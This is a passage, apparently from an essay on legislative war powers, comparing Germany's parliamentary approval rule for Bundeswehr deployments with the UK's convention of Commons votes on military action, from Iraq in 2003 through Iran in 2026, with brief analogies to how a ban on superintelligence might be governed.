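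The second was constitutional tradition. On 28 October 1918, two weeks before the armistice, a reform required the Kaiser to get parliament's consent before declaring war, and the Weimar constitution kept that rule for the president (Hufeld 2020, *25 Jahre wehrverfassungsrechtlicher Parlamentsvorbehalt*).

The third was the system of parliamentary control that the Basic Law still contained. The Basic Law provides for a defence committee with powers of investigation and a parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, and it requires the budget to show the forces' numbers and organization.

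From these provisions the judges concluded that the constitution did not leave the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, to the executive alone as a source of power. They called it a "parliamentary army". Wiefelspütz (2010), in *Parlamentsvorbehalt*, writes that the Bundeswehr suddenly became a parliamentary army, to the surprise of parliament, among others.

The derivation can be challenged on two grounds. Parliament's decision to delete an article is at least as good evidence that it gave the power up. The precedents from 1918 and Weimar also concerned declarations of war, which governments now hardly ever issue. The Federal Constitutional Court answered the second point in 2003, when it held that a gradual slide into armed conflict is equivalent to an official entry into war because governments no longer declare wars.

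Still, the reasoning made the rule harder to remove than a statute. An ordinary majority can repeal a statute, but to remove the parliamentary reservation, as German lawyers call the rule, opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to amend the Basic Law. The moratorium in Sanders's data center bill would not have this protection.

Before the 1994 judgment, most constitutional lawyers thought that the Basic Law allowed far fewer missions than the court then permitted. The judgment therefore replaced a near-ban with case-by-case votes, but the Bundestag never voted on that change. IALANA's *Die Rechtsprechung des BVerfG z ParlBetG* (2015), a paper by a lawyers' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, complains that the court thereby prevented parliamentary and public debate about a fundamental change in NATO's role. A ban on superintelligence faces a similar risk, because judges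 or officials could end all or most of it by reinterpreting its terms.

The court left much to the government. The Bundestag cannot order a deployment against the government's wishes, and once it has consented, the government decides how to carry out the mission. The court has been even less willing to give parliament a vote on earlier decisions. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984), it rejected a case the Greens had brought over the government's consent to US nuclear missiles on German soil. In 2001 it refused to require parliament's approval for NATO's new strategic concept. The Bundestag thus votes on sending the soldiers, often after the government has made commitments to its allies.

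### The Act of 2005

In 1994 the judges invited parliament to work out the details, which took almost eleven years. The Parliamentary Participation Act, which entered into force on 24 March 2005, requires parliament's consent for a deployment if soldiers are involved in armed operations or if such involvement "is to be expected". This requirement is therefore broader than the State Department's 1975 reading of "hostilities".

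Planning and preparation do not need parliament's approval, so the government can position forces while parliament deliberates. In February 2024 the frigate *Hessen* left for the Red Sea about two weeks before the Bundestag approved the ship's part in an EU mission to protect merchant ships from Houthi attacks. Humanitarian help is also exempt if soldiers carry weapons only for self-defence and nobody expects them to be drawn into fighting.

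For everything else, the government must send the Bundestag a request that states:

- the task and the area of operations;
- the legal basis;
- the maximum number of soldiers and the capabilities they will bring;
- the planned duration;
- the expected cost and how the government will pay for it.

The Bundestag can approve or reject the request but cannot amend it, so members who want different terms have to press for them before the cabinet adopts the text. Once the Bundestag approves the terms, they bind the government, and a minister who wants more soldiers, a larger area or more time has to come back for another vote. This fits the division of labour that the court drew in 1994, because ministers still decide the size and length of a mission, though they have to do so in advance and in writing. The Rühe Commission thought ministers often set the limits too tightly and advised them to leave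 more room, above all on troop numbers and the area of operations.

For small missions, the government can request a simplified procedure. Consent is then automatic unless, within seven days, a parliamentary group or 5 percent of the members asks for a debate. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), the official text of the Act, lists the typical cases, including scouting parties armed only for self-defence and individual soldiers on exchange with allied forces.

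By 2015 the Bundestag had approved only four requests in this way, all of them extensions of missions in Sudan. The Commission traced the failure to the rule that silence counts as consent. Opponents of a mission had to demand a debate to show that they disagreed, and the forerunner of today's Left Party had announced that it would do so every time. The government stopped using the procedure, which was meant to spare parliament minor votes, in 2007. The party's wish to be seen voting no was reasonable in a system where consent is supposed to carry responsibility.

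The Act also lets the government send troops without a prior vote when danger is imminent, or to rescue people whose lives a public debate would endanger. The government must inform the Bundestag and promptly ask for its consent. If the Bundestag refuses, the mission must end, but the part already carried out remains lawful.

Finally, the Bundestag can revoke its consent at any time. It appears never to have done so, but mandates usually last a year or less, so members who have lost faith in a mission can instead vote against renewal.

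### Radar planes over Turkey

Two governments have tried to do without a vote, and the court's rulings on them show how far judges can enforce the rule.

In February 2003, with an American attack on Iraq approaching, Turkey told its NATO allies that it felt threatened and became the first member to ask for consultations under Article 4 of the treaty. NATO moved AWACS aircraft to Turkey on 26 February to watch Turkish airspace. These planes carry radar but no weapons. German soldiers made up about a third of the crews and took part in all 105 flights before the mission ended on 17 April.

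Gerhard Schröder, the SPD chancellor, told the Bundestag on 19 March that the planes were on routine and purely defensive flights and that no vote was needed. The next day the FDP, now in opposition, moved that he should ask for one, but the motion failed by 274 votes to 303. The FDP then applied for an interim order. The judges weighed the consequences of granting it against those of refusing it and turned the application down on 25 March, and the flights continued.

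The Federal Constitutional Court eventually ruled for the FDP. Its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) requires a parliamentary vote where there is a concrete expectation that German soldiers will be involved in armed conflict. A mere possibility is not enough, because almost any military operation could lead to armed conflict. There must be tangible evidence that force may follow, based on the mission's purpose, the political and military situation and the soldiers' powers, and the use of force must be close at hand.

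The court held that Germany needed parliament's prior approval to take part in NATO's AWACS flights over Turkey in 2003, because its soldiers could be expected to be drawn into fighting. Iraq had threatened every American ally in the region. On 18 March NATO's commander asked for new rules that would let his forces attack aircraft entering Turkish airspace with plainly hostile intent, and the AWACS crews, which had been keeping watch for eight to ten hours a day, began doing so around the clock. If Iraq had attacked, the crews would have passed targets to missile batteries and fighter pilots at once, leaving no time to consult parliament. Approval was required even though the aircraft were unarmed, the mission was defensive, and Iraq never attacked.

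The court also held that the government has no margin of judgment on whether soldiers are likely to be drawn into fighting. Judges review the question in full and must resolve any doubt in parliament's favor. Schröder's lawyers had described the flights as "alliance routine", and the judges replied that this military term had no legal weight. Obama's lawyers had much more success with their four factors on Libya in 2011, largely because no American judge examined them.

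The lost motion also did not count against the FDP, whereas lost votes had counted against the members of Congress in *Campbell v. Clinton*. The German judges saw the lost vote as a sign that the FDP had done what it could to make the Bundestag assert its rights. This follows from what the rule protects, because if the right to decide belongs to parliament as a whole, a majority loyal to the chancellor should not be able to give it away by voting with him.

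But the judgment came five years after the planes had returned, and Schröder had left office in 2005. The court declared that his government had violated the Bundestag's rights, and no one faced any further consequences. The Commission noted that the judges had refused the interim order although a violation already seemed fairly likely, because they give the government more leeway in urgent proceedings. A court that works this way can set rules for later deployments but will seldom stop one that is already under way.

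It is also odd that Schröder avoided the vote, since a coalition that could defeat the FDP's motion could probably have passed a mandate. Most of his members opposed the war in Iraq, and he may have wanted to spare them a vote that could look like support for it.

### The Libyan rescue

Governments continued to read the rule narrowly after the 2008 judgment. On 26 February 2011, as Libya slid into civil war, two German transport planes with armed soldiers aboard flew to Nafurah, near an oil field, and took 132 people, 22 of them Germans, to Crete. The foreign minister had telephoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups the evening before. When the Greens asked for a retrospective vote, he replied that the mission had been humanitarian, and later that nobody had expected the soldiers to fight.

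The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* (2015) rejected both arguments. The soldiers had flown into a collapsing state, and the operation had up to 1,000 troops available to free German citizens by force if necessary. A humanitarian purpose did not exempt the mission, and neither did its small size, since any limited action can grow into a longer one. The court also confirmed that the rule covers missions Germany undertakes alone, as well as those with NATO or the UN.

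The Greens nevertheless lost. The rescue was over before the Bundestag could have voted, and the judges saw no point in a vote that could neither continue nor stop it. Most legal scholars who had written on the question thought that parliament should vote anyway. The judges disagreed because whether a finished operation was lawful is a matter for the court, not the Bundestag. In such a case, the government must promptly and fully explain its reasons and the operation, normally in writing and to all members. The soldiers' association DBwV observed in its *Infopapier Pegasus* (2015) that the Greens had lost the case but perhaps won on the substance.

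The judges tried to limit their exception for urgent cases, reasoning that ministers could otherwise make an emergency power their usual way of deciding. A government that calls a situation urgent has to convince the court that the situation was urgent on the facts it knew at the time, and the court gives it no benefit of the doubt.

This seems a sensible balance for a rescue that lasts one afternoon, but it is less reassuring for quick acts with lasting effects. Applied to AI, it would mean that a developer or ministry that released a dangerous system during a parliamentary recess would owe the legislature only a report.

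The evacuation of Kabul in 2021 fell between the two kinds of case. German aircraft began flying people out on 16 August, the day after the Taliban took the city, and the Bundestag approved the operation on 25 August, a day before the last German flights. The government followed the rules by asking for consent while the operation was still running. But by then a refusal would have done little except leave people behind.

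### Why the Bundestag never says no

The Commission explains the record of 138 approvals and no refusals by noting that in a parliamentary system the government normally has a majority, so it can normally get consent for what it thinks necessary. The record may also mean that the vote is a formality, but many mandates passed with opposition votes as well, which suggests real agreement, or at least a shared wish to be a dependable ally.

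The figure may also leave out the cases that matter most, because a government that expects to lose will not send a request. It is hard to know how often that has happened, since a request that ministers never wrote leaves no record. Parliaments elsewhere do sometimes refuse. On 1 March 2003, while Schröder was avoiding a vote on the AWACS flights, Turkey's parliament rejected its government's plan to let American forces invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The German record cannot show whether legislatures with a veto change what governments do across many countries, which is a statistical question.

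The closest call came in November 2001, when Schröder wanted to send up to 3,900 soldiers to the American-led operation that followed the September 11 attacks. The opposition was willing to support him, so the mandate was safe. But so many members of his coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had said they would vote no that he could not be sure of a majority from his own side. He therefore tied the deployment to a vote of confidence under Article 68 of the Basic Law, so members who rejected the mission would also be voting to bring down the government.

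Schröder won on 16 November by 336 votes to 326, two more than he needed. The conservatives and the FDP supported the deployment but voted against it because they would not express confidence in him. Some Greens opposed the deployment but voted for it to save the coalition. The tally is therefore a poor guide to what the Bundestag thought about Afghanistan. *Quo Vadis Democratic Control*, an article on this decision and the court's ruling that month on NATO's strategy, warned that parliament's already weak control of foreign policy could weaken further.

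The Commission lists the confidence vote among the strengths of the system because it can produce majorities even for controversial missions. It does help governments in this way, but it weakens parliament's vote as a check on them, because a prime minister or chancellor can turn any vote on a dangerous act into a vote on whether he stays in office. An American president cannot do this, although he can threaten members of his party with primary challengers.

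Governments can also avoid a vote by classing a mission as unarmed. The Commission wanted to make this easier by having the law presume that soldiers on certain missions, such as logistics, medical care, training and observation, are not involved in armed operations if they go unarmed or carry weapons only for self-defence. It also wanted the Act to state that soldiers at the headquarters of NATO, the EU or similar organizations need no mandate, unless they are in an area of conflict or operate weapons there. Secret special forces missions already bypass the ordinary procedure. The Commission would have written that practice into the Act and added an oral report to two committees after each mission.

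The 2008 judgment would have limited any such presumption, because "deployment of armed forces" is a constitutional concept that parliament cannot redefine by statute. Judges could still have found that a training mission in a dangerous place needed a vote. A 2016 reform bill included most of the Commission's recommendations, according to the constitutional lawyer Heiko Sauer, but it never became law.

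Another limit is that the court protects parliament's right to decide but does not review whether parliament decided well. In December 2015, within days of the cabinet's decision, the Bundestag approved a deployment against the Islamic State. The Left Party's group sued, arguing that the mission had no proper basis in the treaties the government relied on. The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) dismissed the application. Once a majority has consented, a minority that thinks the operation is unlawful has little to gain from this kind of suit.

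### The allies' complaint

The most persistent criticism in Germany is that the vote binds too much. NATO members increasingly share equipment and crews, and if one country withdraws its people, the others may be unable to operate. *When Germany Sends Troops Abroad* (Brose 2013) argued for a limited reform of the Act. In March 2014, the coalition of conservatives and Social Democrats set up the Rühe Commission to study how to preserve parliament's rights under closer military integration. The Left Party and the Greens refused to take their four seats.

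Witnesses told the Commission that allies were not sure Germany would provide its share of units such as the AWACS fleet when NATO decided to act. Allies had doubts partly because Germany at first kept its crews out of AWACS flights over Afghanistan in early 2011, then withdrew them a few weeks later when NATO intervened in Libya.

The Commission's own findings undercut the complaint, because both decisions were the government's. Ministers had been sceptical about Libya from the start, had abstained in the UN Security Council, and never asked the Bundestag for a mandate. When they asked for one for the Afghan flights, the Bundestag granted it. IALANA therefore questioned whether these examples showed any need to change the Act. The Commission still thought the allies' perception mattered, accurate or not, because it could influence how far they were prepared to rely on Germany.

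The complaint still identifies a real conflict between promising in advance and deciding at the time. If Germany commits crews to a shared fleet, the promise is conditional if parliament can refuse to send them when the time comes, and the vote is a formality if it cannot. In 2008 the judges upheld parliament's power to decide at the time. They accepted that parliament cannot go back on NATO's decisions without political damage, but reasoned that pressure from an alliance makes it all the more important for the people's representatives to have the last word on sending soldiers.

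The Commission proposed keeping the requirement that a vote precede every armed deployment. It also proposed that the government report each year on the shared capabilities Germany has promised to supply, so that members would understand the commitments before a crisis forced them to vote. Even without the two most sceptical parties, the Commission left the core of the rule alone, which is fairly good evidence that the rule has become settled.

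The government's commitments constrain the Bundestag most when an ally is attacked. If NATO invoked Article 5, its mutual defence clause, Germany would still need the Bundestag's consent to send troops abroad, according to the research service's note *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025). The Bundestag could in theory refuse, but a refusal would probably conflict with Germany's treaty obligations, and the note describes parliament's political freedom to decide as largely restricted. A separate vote would be unnecessary only if Germany itself were attacked, because the resolution declaring a state of defence also authorizes the use of the armed forces, at home and abroad.

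## The view that political custom is enough: the UK Commons votes on Iraq and Syria

In August 2013 the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion that could have led to British air strikes on Syria. David Cameron, the prime minister, could legally have ordered the strikes anyway, but he accepted the result that night and Britain did not strike. Donald Trump, by contrast, ignored the resolution on Iran that both chambers of Congress adopted in June 2026.

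Some scholars concluded that custom alone can bind a government. The political scientist James Strong made the fullest case for this in *Why parliament now decides on war* (2014), arguing that votes on Iraq, Libya and Syria had created a convention that gave MPs a political veto. Strong thought few prime ministers would break it, because they would then be fighting a war that the public and MPs regarded as illegitimate.

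The argument rests on a prime minister's self-interest. If most MPs support him, a vote helps him because the opposition has to take a public position before the fighting starts, and allies and enemies can see that the policy will probably last. If most MPs oppose him, he would be unwise to fight, since the same MPs can remove his government. Refusing a vote therefore hurts him politically. *Does Parliament decide on war?* (Strong, 2023) later argued that refusing is also pointless unless most MPs oppose the policy, in which case he would do better to change it.

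A rule based on custom needs no definition of hostilities, no deadline and no judge. It also has no text for government lawyers to work around, as lawyers for American presidents have done for decades with the War Powers Resolution. But it works only if the prime minister expects to suffer politically for ignoring it.

### The royal prerogative

Ministers send forces abroad under the royal prerogative, the set of powers they exercise in the Crown's name without needing an Act of Parliament. The Victorian lawyer A. V. Dicey called the prerogative a "residue of discretionary or arbitrary authority" from the days when monarchs governed. Judges do not review decisions to deploy troops under it.

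Parliament can take a prerogative power away by statute, but ministers have some control over whether such a bill proceeds. Bills that affect the prerogative need the monarch's consent, which the monarch gives or withholds on ministers' advice. According to *Taming the UK’s war prerogative*, a 1999 bill that would have required Parliament's approval for military action against Iraq fell before its second reading because it affected the prerogative.

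For most of the twentieth century, MPs debated wars but did not vote on them. Governments held these debates on a motion to adjourn the House, so any vote was only on whether MPs should stop sitting. By Strong's count, the Commons voted directly on a military deployment once in that century, on Korea in 1950. Winston Churchill, then in opposition, wanted a vote to show how few MPs were against the war, and Clement Attlee agreed. Margaret Thatcher held no such vote on the Falklands in 1982. Tony Blair held none on the bombing of Iraq in 1998, or on Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Afghanistan over the next three years.

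### Iraq, 18 March 2003

Blair did not want a vote on Iraq either. For much of 2002 he refused even a debate, saying he had not yet decided anything. That summer Graham Allen, a Labour MP and former whip, organized an unofficial sitting of the Commons. A retired Speaker agreed to chair it and the BBC offered to broadcast it. Blair gave in and recalled Parliament in September, though only for an adjournment debate. He maintained until after January 2003 that he would decide on war and MPs would then discuss it.

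On 26 February, 199 MPs, most of them Labour, backed an amendment declaring the case for war unproven, according to Dawn's *Blair suffers MPs revolt over Iraq* (2003). The revolt in his own party led Blair to concede a late vote on the war itself, hoping to win back some of the rebels and gain the legitimacy he had failed to get from the UN Security Council.

RFE/RL (2003) reported that Britain had deployed some 45,000 troops by the time MPs voted on 18 March. Blair told MPs the choice was "to stand British troops down now and turn back" or to hold firm (Hansard (2003), the official record of debates). Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, and two other ministers had resigned in protest.

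The House voted twice. It first rejected, by 396 votes to 217, a rebel amendment stating that the case for war had not been established. BBC News' *Blair wins war backing amid revolt* (2003) reports that 139 of the 217 were Labour MPs. The House then passed the government's motion, which supported "all means necessary" to disarm Iraq, by 412 to 149. Between the two votes, the number of MPs voting against the government fell by 68, the number absent rose from 42 to 94, and the government gained 16 votes, according to tallies on the voting-record site TheyWorkForYou. Strong argues that some opponents of the war abstained or switched sides out of solidarity with troops who were about to fight.

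A defeat would probably have meant withdrawing those troops and replacing Blair as prime minister. He never formally declared the vote a matter of confidence, but he warned MPs that if they chose to turn back, "I will not be party to such a course." The threat worked on Labour members who disliked the war but supported the rest of his program. Like Gerhard Schröder over Afghanistan in 2001, Blair could count on opposition votes for the deployment and had more to fear from his own side. The Conservative leader, Iain Duncan Smith, was keener on the invasion than Blair but had made clear that he would not support the government in a confidence vote.

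The vote did little to restrain Blair. It came two days before the invasion, which the United States would have launched without Britain, and MPs relied on intelligence and legal advice that many later felt had misled them. The vote mattered as a precedent. Cook wrote that he had not stopped the war but had secured "the right of parliament to decide on war."

### How one vote became an expectation

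The Iraq vote alone did not establish a convention, and Attlee's successors had ignored the Korean precedent for half a century. After Iraq, leading politicians in all three main parties began to say that MPs were owed a vote. In May 2007 William Hague, then the Conservative foreign affairs spokesman, argued that Parliament should not have to depend on an "act of generosity" by the prime minister. He moved a motion to make the Iraq precedent the norm, and it passed with the Labour government's support.

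As prime minister, Cameron first applied the precedent in March 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi in Libya. He announced on a Friday that Britain, with a UN mandate, would join the intervention and that the Commons would vote the following Monday. The first air strikes took place over the weekend, and on Monday MPs approved the action by 557 votes to 13.

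Several MPs objected that the vote came after military action had begun. Once forces are in action, opponents have to ask colleagues to withdraw them, which is harder than asking colleagues not to send them. Hague, by then foreign secretary, promised that in similar circumstances the government would arrange a special sitting so that MPs could vote first. Even so, Libya was an easy test, because the mandate made the policy popular and Cameron had no serious prospect of losing.

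Later that year the government acknowledged the convention in the Cabinet Manual, its guide to how it operates. According to *Whither the War Powers Convention?* (Fikfak and Hooper, 2018), the manual stated that MPs should get "an opportunity to debate the matter" before the government committed troops, unless an emergency made a debate inappropriate.

This promises less than Strong's account of the convention. It offers a debate, and MPs had debated wars for generations without deciding whether to fight them. It mentions only troops, so it is unclear whether it covers aircraft, drones or missiles. It does not define an emergency, and the government decides whether there is one. The consultation clause of the War Powers Resolution has a similar weakness.

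### Syria, 29 August 2013

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. Britain, the United States and France blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and prepared to punish it with air strikes. Cameron honored Hague's promise and recalled MPs from their summer break a few days early.

He expected the Labour leader, Ed Miliband, to support him, and weakened his motion at Miliband's request. The final text, in Hansard (2013), deplored the attack and agreed that the response might "require military action that is legal, proportionate" and aimed at saving lives. It did not authorize strikes, and it provided for another vote after UN inspectors had reported. On the day, Miliband proposed his own, slightly more cautious amendment. The Liberal Democrat Menzies Campbell told the House he could find "no difference of substance or principle" between it and the motion.

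MPs rejected the amendment by 332 votes to 220 and the motion by 285 to 272, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013). The motion failed because Labour opposed it and 39 Conservatives and 17 Liberal Democrats from Cameron's coalition withheld their support.

Strong (2015), in *Interpreting the Syria vote*, found that 492 of the 575 MPs who voted at least once supported either the motion or the amendment, but nobody supported both. About 86 percent of those voting had therefore backed some version of nearly the same policy, yet the House approved neither version. Party rivalry and Iraq explain much of this. Ministers published an intelligence assessment and a summary of the legal case, and many MPs trusted the policy less as a result, because Blair had offered them the same kinds of document ten years earlier. Backbenchers repeatedly asked the deputy prime minister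 to confirm that the government would not use a yes vote to justify immediate strikes, and they did not believe him when he did.

Cameron also lacked Blair's means of pressuring rebels. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 had stopped prime ministers from making an ordinary vote a matter of confidence, so rebels could defeat him without risking an election. Strong thinks the threat of an election would probably have won Cameron the handful of votes he needed. Parliament repealed the Act in 2022, so a prime minister can again make a vote on war a matter of confidence.

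Immediately after the result, Miliband asked Cameron to confirm that he would not use the royal prerogative to join the action regardless, and Cameron replied, "I can give that assurance". Cameron was the first prime minister to lose a vote on military action since Lord North in 1782. He could have read the result narrowly, because the motion would only have approved the principle of a response and promised a second vote. He obeyed the unclear result anyway, which is perhaps the best evidence for the convention.

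The vote also affected American policy. Strong writes that Barack Obama, having lost his main ally, postponed American action indefinitely. On 31 August 2013, two days after the vote in London, Obama announced that he would ask Congress to authorize the strikes. In the same speech, he mentioned the British defeat and insisted that he did not need Congress's permission. Neither chamber had voted by the time Russia brokered a deal under which Assad agreed to give up his chemical weapons. It is hard to know how much the British vote contributed to this outcome, because Congress was no keener on the strikes than Parliament. Still, Obama asked Congress first, which he had not done over Libya.

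Cameron's obedience also depended on his position. A prime minister needs the confidence of the Commons to keep his job, so he has to care what MPs think even when the law lets him ignore them. A similar custom could restrain ministers who wanted to build or license a superintelligence, but it would not restrain a private AI company, whose head does not need the confidence of MPs.

### How the exceptions grew

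Cameron went back to the Commons twice. On 26 September 2014 MPs voted by 524 to 43 for air strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq. Cameron left Syria out of the motion to secure Miliband's support. Several MPs thought this restriction absurd because the group operated on both sides of the border. On 2 December 2015 MPs voted by 397 to 223 to extend the campaign to Syria.

Between those votes, British pilots embedded with allied forces flew strikes in Syria, as the government disclosed in July 2015 in answer to a freedom of information request from the human rights group Reprieve. The Ministry of Defence held that embedded personnel act under the host country's command. That may be correct as a matter of military organization, but British pilots were still bombing in Syria without the Commons' approval.

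The next month Cameron approved two drone strikes on Islamic State members in Syria without consulting MPs. He argued that he had to act quickly and in secret against an imminent threat, and he met little resistance. In an interview for Oxford Research Group's *The War Powers Convention*, Strong said there is not much point in voting on a single operation that has already finished. Germany's constitutional court had taken a similar view of the Nafurah rescue.

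The convention never covered some other operations. Parliament has no say over special forces or intelligence operations. In 2013 the government sent military aircraft, without a vote, to help the French campaign in Mali. The government's reasons, according to the Institute for Government, were that the request was an emergency, the mission supported a UN resolution, and British forces would not be fighting. The briefing *Mind the Gap* warned that a wide range of activity could fall outside the convention if governments were unwilling to submit to it or MPs were badly informed.

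The custom may have influenced how Britain fights. Remote warfare means supporting local forces with drones, trainers and special forces instead of sending large numbers of troops. *RWP In Focus* (2018) argued that the 2013 defeat had made this approach more attractive, because ministers who fear losing a vote can use it without holding one. If so, a custom meant to give MPs control over war led to some wars being fought with less scrutiny from them. But the evidence is mostly commentators' opinions, and remote warfare has other attractions, such as fewer British casualties.

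The largest exception came in April 2018, when Theresa May joined the United States and France in bombing Assad's chemical weapons facilities after another chemical attack in Syria. Strong considers the operation essentially identical to the one MPs had blocked in 2013. May did not recall Parliament from its Easter recess, and informed the House when it returned.

She defended the decision in terms Cameron had avoided, telling MPs that Parliament's responsibility was to hold her to account for such decisions, "but it is my responsibility as Prime Minister to make these decisions". She also claimed to be observing the convention, which she read as requiring advance consultation only for deployments on the scale of the Iraq war, when forces take weeks to assemble. That reading would exclude Libya and the campaign against the Islamic State, both of which Cameron had put to MPs for approval.

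The government never asked MPs to approve the strikes, but MPs voted twice afterwards on motions from Labour MPs. The government won one of these votes, on a motion by the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, by 317 to 256. Some accounts of the episode wrongly state that no vote followed the strikes.

Strong compared the two Syria decisions and found that 56 Conservative and Democratic Unionist MPs who had opposed Cameron or abstained in 2013 supported May, while only 13 who had voted with Cameron failed to support her. Some said they had been wrong in 2013. He therefore thinks May would probably have won a vote beforehand. But he found that her decision to act first mattered most, since "you cannot lose a vote you do not call". In 2013 MPs had imagined everything that might go wrong, whereas in 2018 they knew the strikes had not provoked Russia or killed large numbers of civilians. Backbenchers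 with doubts also no longer had to feel responsible for starting the violence.

The argument for relying on custom depends on a prime minister knowing whether she has a majority. May led a minority government that relied on Democratic Unionist votes, and she could not be certain she had one. A leader in that position has a clear advantage in acting first, because MPs tend to forgive an operation that goes well. They would presumably punish one that went badly, but that is a poor substitute for a prior vote when the act cannot be undone.

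Two scholars who had expected a vote admitted their mistake. *The United Kingdom’s weakened war prerogative convention* (Lagassé, 2018) begins "So, I was wrong". Strong made the same admission in *How (Not) to Kill a Constitutional Convention*, but he concluded that May had amended the convention without destroying it. He reasoned that she would not have bothered to claim she was following a convention that did not exist. The same argument could be made for the War Powers Resolution, since American presidents claim to comply with it. The argument shows that a rule still has some influence on how leaders justify themselves, which is less than Strong originally claimed for the convention. He now holds that conventions "permit governments to do whatever parliament is willing to let them do". On that view, the convention cannot secure a vote for MPs who want one if the majority prefers not to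 be asked.

Rishi Sunak followed May's example in January 2024, when Britain joined American strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. O'Grady reports in *Does the government need parliament's approval to take military action?* that Sunak called a cabinet meeting and briefed the Speaker, the Labour leader Keir Starmer and Labour's defence spokesman. He did not consult MPs as a whole. Briefing the opposition's leaders gave him some assurance that they would not attack the decision, without the risk of a vote.

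### Iran, 2026

Starmer had to decide how to apply the custom when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, more than a year and a half after he became prime minister. He kept Britain out of the attack and refused to let American aircraft use British bases for it. The next evening he agreed to a narrower request, allowing American aircraft to use British bases to strike Iranian missile depots and launchers. He called this defensive because Iran was firing missiles at countries across the region. The aircraft would probably fly from Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean and Fairford in Gloucestershire, according to The Irish Times' *Starmer’s cautious Iran policy sparks Tory fury and Trump disappointment* (2026). RAF jets were already shooting down Iranian drones.

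Starmer told the Commons about these decisions on 2 March, after he had made them. In his *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), he defended the initial refusal by saying that "it is my duty to judge what is in Britain's national interest", which is close to what May had said in 2018. MPs could question him, and Conservatives shouted "shame" because they thought he had done too little. *Starmer, Iran, and Parliament's role in war powers*, from the podcast Parliament Matters, noted that he had authorized the defensive action before any Commons statement or vote. I found no record of a later vote.

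The word "defensive" mattered because a 2018 House of Commons Library briefing, as reported by The Independent, had suggested that ministers should seek prior approval for military action "in an offensive" role. If an air strike on a depot inside Iran is defensive, very little that Britain might do in a war would need approval. Duncan Smith, who was still an MP, asked why the RAF did not carry out such strikes itself if the government thought them defensive, and Starmer did not answer him.

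The Cabinet Manual also leaves out the lending of bases, since it covers only committing troops. Turkey's parliament had been able to turn American forces away in 2003, but British MPs could only ask how ministers were using their discretion. One asked the Ministry of Defence whether Britain could approve or refuse individual American targets. The minister, Al Carns, answered that the agreement covered "specific and limited defensive action" and declined to discuss operations, according to *Iran* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. In April he told another questioner that the government considered such permissions case by case. In July, *PM Burnham approves continued US use of UK bases* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham had kept the arrangement after succeeding Starmer. It was published by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster that describes the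 American strikes as aggression.

Supporters of the custom can still point to some evidence in this record. Britain stayed out of the opening attack, unlike in 2003, and Starmer told MPs that the lessons of Iraq included the need for a legal basis and a plan for the aftermath. He may have feared his own backbenchers as much as he respected those lessons, and the convention is supposed to work through that fear. But he also judged the attack a mistake, and he could have acted on that judgment without a convention, so the convention's effect is impossible to isolate.

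### Attempts to write the rule down

Parliamentary committees have recommended a clearer rule for more than twenty years. The Commons Public Administration Committee in 2004 and the Lords Constitution Committee in 2006 both said that Parliament ought to decide on war, but they differed on whether that required an Act.

Gordon Brown's government replied in 2007 with a consultation paper proposing that ministers seek the Commons' approval for "significant, non-routine deployments" into armed conflict. It preferred to let a convention develop, mainly because, as the Ministry of Justice explained in a follow-up paper, Parliament itself interprets a convention, whereas judges would interpret a statute. The government did not publish a draft bill.

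In September 2013, days after the Syria vote, the Commons Political and Constitutional Reform Committee said that practice on conflict decisions seemed to have outpaced the law. Ministers in Cameron's coalition accepted that the convention was politically binding but wanted to keep deployments out of the courts. In 2016 his government formally refused to legislate, saying that it needed to be able to respond to circumstances it could not predict and wished "to avoid such decisions becoming subject to legal action", according to the New Statesman. May repeated the point about flexibility to the Commons in April 2018 (Parallel Parliament, *Military Action Overseas*, 2018).

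Germany's experience with the AWACS flights suggests that the fear of judges interfering in military operations is exaggerated, at least while those operations are under way. British ministers may worry more about a later ruling that a war was unlawful, because it would still count against them after they left office, whereas people soon forget a lost argument about a convention.

The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee tried again in 2019 with a much more modest plan. According to UK Parliament's summary, its report would have left the power to deploy forces with the government under the prerogative. The committee wanted the Commons to pass a resolution setting out when MPs expected ministers to consult them. PoliticsHome's *MPs demand greater say in approving use of military force* reports that it also wanted the government to share sensitive information with MPs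 regularly, instead of selectively when it needed their votes. Nothing came of the resolution. Strong argues that this was because it would not have been binding and so would not have changed anything of substance. That seems slightly harsh, because an agreed text would at least have made it harder for a prime minister to redefine the convention while claiming to observe it, as May had done the year before.

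James Gray (2015), then a Conservative MP on the Defence Committee, suggested a statute instead of votes. Parliament would write into law the acceptable reasons for going to war and the acceptable ways of fighting and ending it. The prime minister would then act without consulting backbenchers on each operation, as he had always done. This would give ministers clear authority, but it would leave the hardest question, whether a particular war met the criteria, to the prime minister or to the judges whom ministers wanted to keep out.

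Backbenchers and smaller parties have proposed requiring parliamentary approval for military action. The Liberal Democrat Richard Foord presented a bill in October 2024, with exemptions for emergencies and treaty obligations and a provision for MPs to approve some deployments afterwards (Westminster Brief's *Military Action Bill* (2024)). Corbyn, by then an independent MP, presented another on 4 March 2026, two days after Starmer's statement on Iran. According to UK Parliament's *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill* (2026), it would also require approval before ministers let other countries use British bases or equipment in an armed conflict, and ministers would have to withdraw permission if Parliament did not agree. This would close the gap that the Iran war exposed. Corbyn presented the bill without a speech, under a procedure that MPs mostly use to register a position,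 and no debate on it has been found.

Strong opposes an Act, though he accepts that ministers would find it harder to ignore than a precedent or a resolution. He thinks a workable Act would need so many exceptions that it might mainly move the argument over whether to fight from the Commons to the courts. He would prefer ministers to understand that consulting Parliament is in their own interest, because it makes them prepare a clear case. He blames Cameron's defeat in 2013 partly on "woolly strategic thinking". This approach leaves the decision to consult to the prime minister's judgment, and Strong's own list of the factors that decide whether MPs get a vote begins with whether the prime minister thinks one is necessary.

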